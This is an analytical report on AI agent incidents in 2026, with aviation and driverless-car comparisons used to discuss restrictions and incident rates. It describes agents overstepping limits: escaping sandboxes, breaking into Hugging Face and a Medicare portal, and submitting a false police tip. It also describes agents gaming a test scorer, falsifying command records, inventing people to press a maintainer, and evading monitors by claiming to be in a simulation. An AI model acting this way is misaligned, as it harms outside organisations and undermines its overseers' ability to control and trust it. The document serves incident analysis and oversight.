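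Finding the cause of an incident can be more useful than calculating the probability that it will happen again. If engineers discover that an agent deletes any database with "old" in its name, they can count those databases instead of treating the next deletion as a matter of chance.

### The decision not to ground the 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed shortly after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive. It had found an unsafe condition that was likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design, so one crash was enough to meet both parts of the test.

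The test required the FAA to act but did not specify how. The directive made airlines add a procedure to the flight manual for recognising and stopping the repeated nose-down movements, but it did not name MCAS. On 3 December an FAA analysis estimated about 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's life if Boeing did not fix the software. The FAA left the aircraft in service, relying on the warning to pilots while Boeing rewrote the software. The House of Representatives' transportation committee published the estimate during its investigation and criticised the FAA's decision in its final report in 2020.

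A rough calculation helps explain that choice. If, say, 4,800 aircraft each flew for 30 years, 15 accidents would amount to about one per 10,000 aircraft-years. At that rate, a few hundred aircraft flying for another eight months would have had about a 2 percent chance of a crash, even without the warning. Grounding them would have cost airlines and Boeing billions of dollars.

But the first crash was already evidence against the FAA's estimate of the crash rate. The fleet had flown only about 150 aircraft-years by then, so at the estimated rate the chance of even one crash was between 1 and 2 percent. Either the FAA had been unlucky or its estimate was much too low. A cautious analyst would have allowed for a rate many times higher. The decision to keep flying depended on that rate and on pilots' ability to follow the new procedure.

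On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. The crew had switched off the motor that was pushing the nose down, as the procedure required, but could not raise the nose by hand at that speed and switched the motor back on. China grounded the MAX the next day. On 12 March European regulators did the same, while the FAA said it had no basis for a grounding. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March, after satellite data and evidence from the wreckage linked the crash to an earlier MAX crash, and kept the grounding in place for 20 months.

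The FAA waited for evidence that the crashes had a common cause before grounding the MAX, although it had known since November that every MAX shared the fault behind the first crash. It should instead have asked Boeing to prove that ordinary crews could cope with the fault if the planes were to keep flying. The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced all the alarms a failed sensor would set off, so there was little evidence to justify relying on the pilots.

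The FAA acted differently in January 2024, when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died, but the next day the agency grounded about 171 aircraft until airlines had inspected them. It initially expected each inspection to take four to eight hours, which made this restriction look much less disruptive than the one it had avoided in 2018.

### When a company withholds information

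On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but struck her, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver. The department cited the safety of the cars and also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information.

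The department said that the video it saw from Cruise ended before the dragging, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise replied that it had shown the full video. A law firm Cruise hired later found that employees had tried to show regulators the full video, but that connection problems had sometimes interfered. It also found that the employees had not pointed out the dragging.

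One crash that a human driver started could not show that Cruise's cars were more dangerous than ordinary ones. But the department relied on Cruise for much of its evidence, so doubts about the company's candour weakened every other record it had supplied. Such doubts alone can justify a restriction, because a regulator that cannot trust the evidence cannot tell whether the system meets the standard.

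The House committee found a similar problem at Boeing. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. If the FAA had known this in December 2018, it would have had a strong reason to doubt that a warning was enough.

### The Hugging Face incident

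In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report what happened next in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

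OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and between 8 and 13 July they sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

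The agents got past several of OpenAI's barriers and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and copied private code, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and announced the link on 21 July.

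No person had told the agents to do this. Their instructions allowed them to use only one specified flaw in each task and warned that other methods would fail. But once the agents began communicating, some assigned work to others, and Wijk and colleagues note that the recipients may have taken these assignments as instructions. The event still fits the agencies' definition of a control incident, which covers groups of agents, but it would be misleading to say that 700 agents each decided separately to attack.

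Accounts of the agents' motive changed as investigators learned more. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. A Hugging Face employee thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A month later, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Among 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed interest in the scorer, but 89 also showed interest in solutions or records of earlier attempts. An AI system labeled the agents' interests, and the investigators did not have time to check the labels in detail. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass the test by illegitimate means.

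Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they wrongly thought the scorer would also read their records to see how they had got them. Much of their later effort, including the attack, was aimed at getting past that check. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and received full marks.

The same belief led agents to tamper with the evidence. About 7 percent of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained falsified records of commands. The falsifications that investigators found were small, obvious tests meant to fool the scorer rather than people, but they could not rule out subtler ones. They also had to delegate much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, and could not rule out that it misled them. Using models from a different family, as the agencies later advised, would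 have reduced this problem.

Communication between the agents made the incident larger. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some results that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. But contact was not the original cause, because in May, before the agents began exchanging messages, one agent had already tried to get past the internet block when a training task required files it could not reach.

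Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI overlooked or failed to act on several near misses. An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet around 26 May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI took the affected service offline and made repairs. It resumed the tests on 7 July, when its incident response leaders still did not understand the importance of the agents' messages.

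A precursor analysis would probably have rated the June alert as serious. Agents had already passed several barriers, and nobody had shown that the remaining ones would hold. Luck may also have helped limit the eventual damage. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same time. Wijk and colleagues do not know why. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents the next day.

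### A faulty test or a disposition of the model

One explanation is that OpenAI built a bad test. In its own trials, no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and OpenAI accepts that some of them may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Agents that were allowed to work longer were also more likely to join the exchange. OpenAI describes the incident as the product of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events".

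The setting clearly mattered. When OpenAI gave models the instructions and harness from its products in early experiments after the incident, their tendency to attack systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI had locked away the research model, so it probably used other models for the comparison. A hundredfold reduction may still leave many attacks if customers run an agent millions of times.

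The other explanation is that the model had acquired a tendency to go outside its limits when stuck. OpenAI found support for this in its training records. One agent was rewarded for copying a hidden program that it was supposed to recreate. Others earned rewards by interfering with their surroundings when the proper tools were missing or broken. Such probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Unauthorised communication stayed about as common during that run, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, increased sharply.

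The agents' reasoning is also evidence that they were not merely confused. They recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical, yet more than 90 percent of those already active in the exchange joined in. By contrast, in some of Anthropic's incidents the same year, test machines were connected to the live internet by mistake while the models had been told they were in an offline simulation, according to TechRadar. A model in that position has much better reason to treat a real company as part of the exercise.

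The presence of GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that the problem was not limited to the research model. But its 5 percent share of the agents that joined is weak evidence of how likely it was to join, because OpenAI withheld details about how many agents it started. GPT-5.6 Sol was as likely to join as the research model if it ran 5 percent of all the agents started, but far less likely if it ran half of them.

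The two explanations largely complement each other. Faulty training tasks appear to have rewarded the behaviour, and a faulty test then gave the model a strong reason to use it. Wijk and colleagues had agreed with OpenAI to leave training out of their six-day inquiry, so the training explanation rests on OpenAI's own account. METR had argued in July that a full investigation should trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and ask whether the planned repairs would address the cause. It acknowledged that this could take weeks or months, as The Decoder reports.

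If the test alone caused the misbehavior, restricting tests would be enough. OpenAI could remove the impossible tasks, shorten the runs, isolate the agents properly and let the model keep working elsewhere. If the model itself tends to misbehave, it could do so wherever it has tools and meets an obstacle. OpenAI would then have to withdraw tools everywhere from the model and any models derived from it, until it had retrained them and new tests showed a change.

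OpenAI did more than it would have needed to if the test alone explained the incident. It blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives. It kept GPT-5.6 Sol in service, relying on the extra safeguards in its products. In September it halted training again after other agents had probed government websites.

OpenAI could separate the two causes by testing the research model on solvable tasks with working tools, and by giving the faulty test to a model that had not received the same training. It would need a far more secure environment than the one it used in July. Until it has those results, the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to give the research model tools again, because wrongly blaming the test risks another attack, while the harm from wrongly blaming the model is losing the use of a prototype that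 OpenAI never intended to sell.

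## Counting incidents and estimating rates

One deletion in 200,000 tasks put the server company's error rate between 0.13 and 28 per million, a range too wide for the company to decide whether to bring back approval. Ten deletions in 2 million tasks would narrow the range to between 2.4 and 9.2 per million, almost entirely above the break-even rate of 2.5. But these estimates depend on an accurate count. The company has to know what counts as an incident, how many tasks could have produced one, what share of the incidents it found, and what other rate to compare the result with.

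### What counts as one incident

In July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One page was a Philadelphia police form for tips about unsolved murders. The model submitted a tip as if it might know something about a case, according to Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*. The tip went to the spam folder, and no detective saw it. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, the model's instructions prohibited creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but did not explicitly prohibit submitting forms.

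The US agencies' definition of a control incident covers breaches of implicit limits, so it would probably include the tip if a false murder tip is a "significant" action. A rule that required the breach of an explicit instruction would exclude it. *The Missing Boundary* excludes actions that a safeguard interrupts, and people could disagree about whether a spam filter interrupted this one.

The tip is one of the cases behind Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). The report describes four kinds of behaviour: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, bypassing a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on the model's web-fetching tool. Anthropic says the known cases had "minimal real-world impact",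 so a company that counted only incidents that caused damage would record almost none of them.

Broad definitions of an incident produce very large totals. The total in Anews' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026), which relays reporting by Axios, includes failed attempts to get past safeguards and some tests in which researchers were trying to make the models misbehave. By then, Anthropic had disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems. Both totals can be right because they count different kinds of incident.

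The count also depends on the unit. In late July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that agents in one of its evaluations had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions in 10 runs, most of them part of a single line of activity by one agent, and treats them all as one security incident. The count is therefore 1 incident, 10 runs or 19 actions. Runs are the best unit for a rate, because AISI also knows how many runs it started.

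### Two rates nearly two thousand times apart

AISI's 10 runs were out of 122. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published the same month, reports a much lower rate, with six of 141,006 runs leading to break-ins at three organisations.

| | AISI | Anthropic, July report |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with an incident | 10 of 122 | 6 of 141,006 |
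| Rate | 8.2% | about 4 in 100,000 |
| 95% interval | about 4.5% to 14.4% | about 1.6 to 9.3 in 100,000 |
| Internet access | deliberately on in every run | Claude "could have obtained" it |
| What counted | out-of-scope action against outsiders, even if it failed | unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems |

Both organisations had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, so the filters don't explain the gap. The main reason is probably that every AISI agent could reach the internet, while Anthropic's models were supposed to be offline and could connect only in some evaluations built by one outside partner, because of a misconfiguration. Runs with no working connection could not have led to a break-in, yet they may make up most of the 141,006. If only one run in 1,000 had a working connection, the rate among those would be 6 in 141, or 4.3 percent,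 about half of AISI's figure. BTW Media makes the same objection to dividing three incidents by 141,006, which it calls the scope of a review and not a failure rate.

The difference in definitions also widens the gap between the two rates. In AISI's worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but he refused. The most serious attempts AISI recorded all failed, so its count might be zero under Anthropic's stricter criterion. Zero incidents in 122 runs would rule out only rates above about 2.5 percent, so that result would be compatible with Anthropic's rate of 4 in 100,000.

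AISI also tested an unusual mix of models and tasks. Agents misbehaved in nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21 percent), one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3 percent), and none of the 44 with five other models, so the 8.2 percent average describes none of these models well. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going out of bounds, though other agents misbehaved even when the task was solvable. One agent also left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent and the true interval is wider than the one in the table.

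AISI's figure can help someone decide whether to give these models open internet access in a hard hacking test. Anthropic's is a public count of the break-ins found in a search of past tests. Neither is an estimate of how often a customer's agent would attack a stranger, and AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

A third figure helps to connect them. Anthropic later built a simulated version of the task in which Mythos 5 had published malicious software on a public registry. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of attempts, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30 percent. A rate of 80 percent can coexist with one of 4 in 100,000, because

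incident rate = how often the situation arises × how often the model misbehaves in it.

Suppose the server agent deletes a mislabelled database in 3 percent of sandbox runs that contain one. If it meets such a database once in 10,000 real tasks, it makes three destructive errors per million tasks, just above the break-even rate. If it meets one in every 100,000, it makes 0.3 per million, well below the break-even rate. The 3 percent can be measured in a sandbox, but estimating how often the agent meets such databases requires records of real work.

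### The incidents a search misses

Anthropic's July count was too low. The company had used AI agents to search the 141,006 transcripts. In August, while collecting material for METR, it found further transcripts from tests with live internet access. These contained a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. Dividing seven runs by 481 million would give a rate of 1.5 in 100 million, thousands of times lower than the July figure. The models' behaviour had not changed, but most of the added transcripts had nothing to do with hacking.

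Finding all four known incidents is encouraging but fairly weak evidence that the search finds everything. If the search catches each incident with probability *d*, it catches all four with probability *d*⁴, which is 5 percent when *d* is 0.47. A search that misses half of all incidents could have produced the same result. Anthropic also knew about the four when it designed the search, and unknown incidents may be harder to recognise.

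The worst incidents can be the hardest to find. When Anthropic tested newer monitors on its three main incidents, the monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 case, which worried the company most. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitors treated this as true. A live blocking monitor caught the behaviour. If a monitor misses serious incidents more often than others, dividing the number it detects by its average detection rate would still underestimate the number of serious ones.

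Two reviewers at the server company could estimate how many failures they missed by searching the same log separately. Suppose one finds 20 failures, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's failures, so she probably found about half of all failures, which puts the total at about 30. Together they found 25, so they missed about five. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate is too low if both reviewers overlook the same kinds of failure, which is likely if they are instances of the same model.

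Victims can't be relied on much to report incidents that would otherwise be missed. The two organisations that Anthropic could reach in July had not noticed the break-ins, and the Philadelphia police learned of the false tip from Anthropic.

### How late discovery distorts a rate

According to AFP's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the model sent the false tip on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

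If every destructive error took 72 days to surface, the server company's 30-day log would contain none, however often the agent failed. After 200 days, the company could count only the first 128 days, or 128,000 tasks, as exposure. Real delays vary, so recent tasks should count, but less than older ones. A company that ignores this will tend to think each new model is safer than the last, because the new model's failures have had less time to surface.

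OpenAI discovered one model's odd behaviour after 10 days and another's after 22, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri*, while Anthropic's January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months. Even a complete list of known delays would make discovery look faster than it is, because it would omit incidents nobody has found yet.

The delay in telling others is a separate problem. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by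 12 August, after a review of billions of runs. On 10 September it emailed the agency responsible, Services Australia, which took the portal offline on 15 September.

The widely quoted delay of 84 days, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, runs from the break-in to the email. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, and about 29 more before it told anyone in Australia. The delay in recording distorts OpenAI's own measure of its failure rate, while the delay in disclosure distorts what everyone else knows and left a security hole open. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian inquiry that the company had wanted more facts first and now thinks it better to share partial information early. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the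 breach might never have come to light without the email.

Organizations outside the AI industry also report incidents slowly. Services Australia took at least 50 days to tell the privacy regulator about 71 percent of the data breaches it reported between 2018 and 2025, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

### Databases, company reviews and reporting laws

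The public AI Incident Database relies on people to submit cases, and editors group reports of the same event. For example, its entry on the escape of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview from a test sandbox combines a document by the company with press articles. The OECD runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in the news. Both are useful for learning what kinds of things go wrong, but they cannot include unpublished events and don't record how many times the systems ran without trouble.

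Disclosure also affects which cases appear in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. Of its 24 incidents from public sources, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its own models. That proportion does not measure Anthropic's share of all incidents. METR's other cases are also a selection. METR found more than 100 solutions in which models had cheated on its tests, and listed the 18 incidents it considered most interesting.

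Companies can review their own records on a large scale. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it had notified more than 100 organisations and was using about 7,000 processors, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, to search some 50 petabytes of records. But each company can review only its own systems and mostly decides what to publish, which is the reason for making some reports compulsory.

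| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | death or injury from loss of control or from stolen or altered model weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, and so raises catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | January 2026 |
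| New York, RAISE Act | largely the same kinds of incident | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | serious incidents involving the most advanced general-purpose models | "without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice, depending on the harm | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | serious incidents involving high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring | 15 days after the provider learns of it, 10 for a death, 2 for the gravest disruptions | in practice, December 2027 or August 2028, when the postponed high-risk rules apply |

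These triggers are narrow. Neither the false tip nor the Medicare break-in killed or injured anyone, so neither seems to meet California's main criteria. The deadlines start when a developer discovers an incident or has reason to believe one occurred, so a developer that finds out after 72 days can still report on time, and a developer that doesn't look for incidents will have few to report. None of the three laws requires developers to report the number of runs or hours in which incidents could have happened, which a regulator would need to calculate a rate.

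On 9 October 2026, US officials said they were also requiring AI companies to notify the parties affected by their models' security incidents. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would welcome a compulsory scheme there.

Better reporting will raise incident totals even if incidents are not becoming more frequent. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced its models' part in the Hugging Face break-in, and by the next day Anthropic had found three incidents dating back as far as April. A chart by date of disclosure would show a sudden jump in incidents in late July. Plotting incidents by the date they happened would reduce this distortion, and running the same search over old and new records would reduce it further. If a regulator punishes a company for a high count without considering how thoroughly it searched, other companies will search less.

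### Comparing one rate with another

OpenAI warns that the six cases it published in September do not show how often such behaviour occurs, but it also gave rates for one of them. In that case, some models summarising their work for later use added instructions to hide mistakes. Mediafax reports that OpenAI's monitoring found such instructions in 2.15 percent of the summaries it checked from the training of GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.27 percent of those from GPT-6 Astra. The eightfold drop is more informative than either percentage, because if the monitor misses half the cases in both models, both rates are too low but the ratio is still correct. The ratio would be misleading if the newer model has become better at making such instructions look innocent, since the monitor would then miss a larger share of its cases.

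Test results may also help to rank models even when they give the wrong rate. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that often reason about what a test is for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the reverse of what one might expect. The tests therefore underestimated how often these models respect warnings, but models that did better on the tests also tended to do better in real use.

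The server company would naturally compare the agent with the administrators who did the work before. If they destroyed one database per 200,000 tasks, the agent's single deletion looks ordinary. But people don't log every mistake, especially one they can repair before anybody notices. The agent's commands are all on record, so the comparison would make it look worse than it is.

### Driverless cars and the human benchmark

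Researchers have worked longest on estimating incident rates for driverless cars. Since 2021, a National Highway Traffic Safety Administration order has required companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Under the 2025 version, companies must report serious crashes within five days and must report lesser crashes monthly if the damage exceeds $1,000. The order does not require companies to report mileage, so crash rates can't be calculated from these reports alone. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes its own mileage.

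A peer-reviewed 2025 study by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo covered 56.7 million driverless miles through January of that year. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (95 percent interval 87 to 99). They also had 85 percent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse, but the interval is wide, from 39 to 99 percent, because there were so few of these crashes. Waymo's later figures, which cover 127 million miles through September 2025, show a 91 percent reduction in serious crashes.

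Most of the dispute concerns the human crash rate used for comparison. The regulator estimates that police never hear about roughly 60 percent of crashes that only damage property and 32 percent of those that injure someone, whereas Waymo has to report even minor crashes. Kusano and colleagues therefore raise the human injury rate by almost half (1/0.68 is 1.47) to allow for unreported crashes. Critics can fairly say that this adjustment favours Waymo, but without it, an 80 percent reduction would still be about 71 percent.

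Location is harder to adjust for. Waymo's taxis drove mostly on city streets in good weather, so a national average that includes country roads and motorways would be a poor benchmark. The study's benchmark covers similar roads in the same counties, but taxis may still spend more time than other cars in the busiest districts, which would make Waymo look less safe than it is.

People also disagree about which human drivers to compare against. The average for all drivers includes people who are drunk or exhausted, and many old cars. That average is appropriate for estimating how many injuries driverless taxis would prevent if they replaced ordinary traffic, but it is too lenient for judging whether Waymo drives as well as a sober professional in a new car. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re partly addressed this by comparing Waymo's insurance claims over 25.3 million miles with claims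 for recent cars that have modern safety features. Waymo still had 90 percent fewer injury claims. Waymo employees helped write both studies, though outsiders can check the crash reports used in the first.

Deaths are still too rare to show whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. At the 2023 US average of about 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have about 1.6 deaths over Waymo's 127 million miles, and would have none about 20 percent of the time. By September 2025, at least two people had died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. In one, a speeding driver ran into stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo. In the other, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo and was then struck by a second car. Counting both gives a rate between 0.2 and 5.7 per 100 million miles, or from about a seventh of the national average to four and a half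 times it. Counting only deaths that a Waymo caused would apparently give zero, but the human rate would then also have to exclude deaths that the driver didn't cause.

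## Choosing a restriction and deciding when to lift it

A company usually has to respond to an incident before it can estimate a failure rate. It can start with a small restriction, add a larger one if the evidence gets worse, and remove either when the evidence improves. How much evidence it needs depends mainly on how serious the restriction's drawbacks are and how easy the restriction is to undo.

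### Restrictions in order of cost

| Restriction | What it costs | Evidence that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a permission | Someone else has to do the few tasks that need it | A reasonable suspicion, such as one near miss |
| Require approval | Staff time on every task | An incident nobody can yet explain, or a failure rate that may well be above break-even |
| Cut network access | Tasks that need live information | One attempt to get past a network limit |
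| Reduce the number of agents | Speed, and any checking the agents do for one another | Unauthorised contact between agents, or tests in which losses fall without the extra agents |
| Limit who may use a capability | Work by customers who have done nothing wrong | Tests in which the capability could cause severe harm and people can get round the safeguards |
| Withhold a release | Months of revenue and of benefits to users | A comparison in which the new model behaves worse than the old one, as with GPT-6.1 Astra |
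| Stop training | Idle staff and computers, and a delay to every later model | Failure of a safeguard that the safety case relies on; for a long stop, a known cause or a measured rate |

The order is only approximate. Cutting off internet access barely hinders an agent that maintains a company's own machines, but it makes a web-research agent nearly useless. A developer can publish a model's weights later but cannot recall them once published, which is a reason to accept weaker evidence for waiting. Every restriction also becomes more burdensome the longer it lasts, so an alert that justifies stopping a training run for an afternoon may not justify stopping it for a month.

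OpenAI adopted a rule of this kind in August 2026. Under its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary goes to the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, which is reasonable when a pause may last only an hour.

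After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had also started with a broad restriction, barring frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that might reach the internet. Staff then reviewed each workload separately, letting some resume while others waited for changes. OpenAI also paused *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on models it planned to release. In mid-August, it was still delaying its largest planned run while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones.

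### What one destructive error justifies

Let *C* be the daily cost of a restriction, *H* the daily loss it would prevent if a suspected fault is real, and *q* the probability that the fault is real. The restriction is worth imposing if

*q* > *C*/*H*.

After the deletion, the server company's engineers suspect a fault that makes the agent destroy one database per 100,000 tasks. If the agent kept full permissions, the fault would cost $20,000 a day on average. Bringing back approval would cost $5,000 a day, and an approver who catches four-fifths of the destructive commands would prevent $16,000 of the daily loss. Approval is therefore worth its cost if the engineers are at least 31 percent sure that the fault is real.

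Limiting the agent to reversible actions is much cheaper. If one task a day needs an irreversible action, and an administrator does it by hand for $50, the limit costs $50 a day. It prevents nearly all of the loss, so it is worth imposing if the suspicion has even a 0.25 percent chance of being right.

With that limit in place, the company has little reason to bring back approval as well. One deletion in 200,000 tasks is compatible with an error rate as high as 28 per million tasks. Even at that rate, errors costing $2,000 each come to less than six cents per task, while approval costs $5. The log would have to contain about 500 destructive errors to justify ending the agent's autonomy too. The limit has to block deletion itself, because taking database moves off the agent's task list would not stop it from deleting a live database while clearing a disk.

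The formula is less useful for a halt to frontier training, because nobody can put a defensible figure on *H*. If the possible loss is unlimited, any suspicion justifies a halt of any length. A developer can still ask whether the incident disproved something it relied on when it decided that training was safe.

### The pause of September and October 2026

On 20 September 2026, OpenAI was training an agent to search stored copies of web pages, without access to the live internet. One task was to use clues to identify who wrote a blog post, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. When its searches turned up nothing useful, the agent probed the network restrictions, found a gap and reached another company's public chatbot. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access* reports that it sent the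 chatbot at least 20 queries, including one for the capital of France.

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about 15 minutes after the agent got out, and a human reviewer started looking at it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and someone stopped it by hand only after about two and a half hours. If the alert had the highest priority, the delay was far longer than the August rule allowed.

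A review then found other agents that had reached outside services by a similar route. Mediafax reports that the monitoring had not rated all these cases as severe as OpenAI expected. In some cases, it had counted an agent's failure to get the information it was looking for as a sign that the agent had stayed contained, even though the agent had sent requests to outside services.

The queries did no apparent harm, but they disproved OpenAI's safety case. The safety case, as quoted in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, and the other cases cast doubt on the second. OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools until it had "validated that the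 gap is resolved and performed additional red-teaming of the system". (*Red-teaming* means attacking a system deliberately to find its weaknesses.) Other models behind the same restrictions could presumably have used the same gap, which supports a broad pause even though the damage alone would not seem to justify one.

According to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026), OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved, even though the reward signal had correctly penalised the behaviour. The company instead planned a new training run with more alignment measures and tests.

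OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying the pause lasted 11 days. That count apparently starts on 20 September, when the affected run stopped. OpenAI decided on the wider pause later and announced it on 25 September, so it may have lasted as little as six days.

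OpenAI based its decision to resume on the repairs it had made, a new restriction and its own tests. It had installed two independent blocks, either of which should have been enough to prevent the September escape. It had also cut frontier training off from the live internet altogether. Agents now practise in an "offline world" of stored web material, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the company tested the new barriers by using its strongest models to attack them.

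In these attacks, agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the internet and communicated with agents they were meant to have no contact with. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI had kept a few connections open after July for purposes such as logging and authentication, and that the attackers found weaknesses in almost every one. OpenAI says it addressed the weaknesses and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before it resumed. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a compression tool that many other companies use, so those companies also benefited from the pause.

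Finding many flaws shows that OpenAI searched seriously, but it is weak evidence that few remain. The company could have estimated how many remained from the overlap between two separate searches. According to Asianet Newsable, it concluded only that it had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors detecting it. A route that is hard to exploit, or one that the monitors would detect, could still exist. The monitors detected one in September, but the run continued for more than two hours.

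Outsiders had not confirmed all of OpenAI's repairs either. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several flaws they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). These flaws are separate from the September gap, though the September safety case also relied on monitoring.

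### Showing that a repair works

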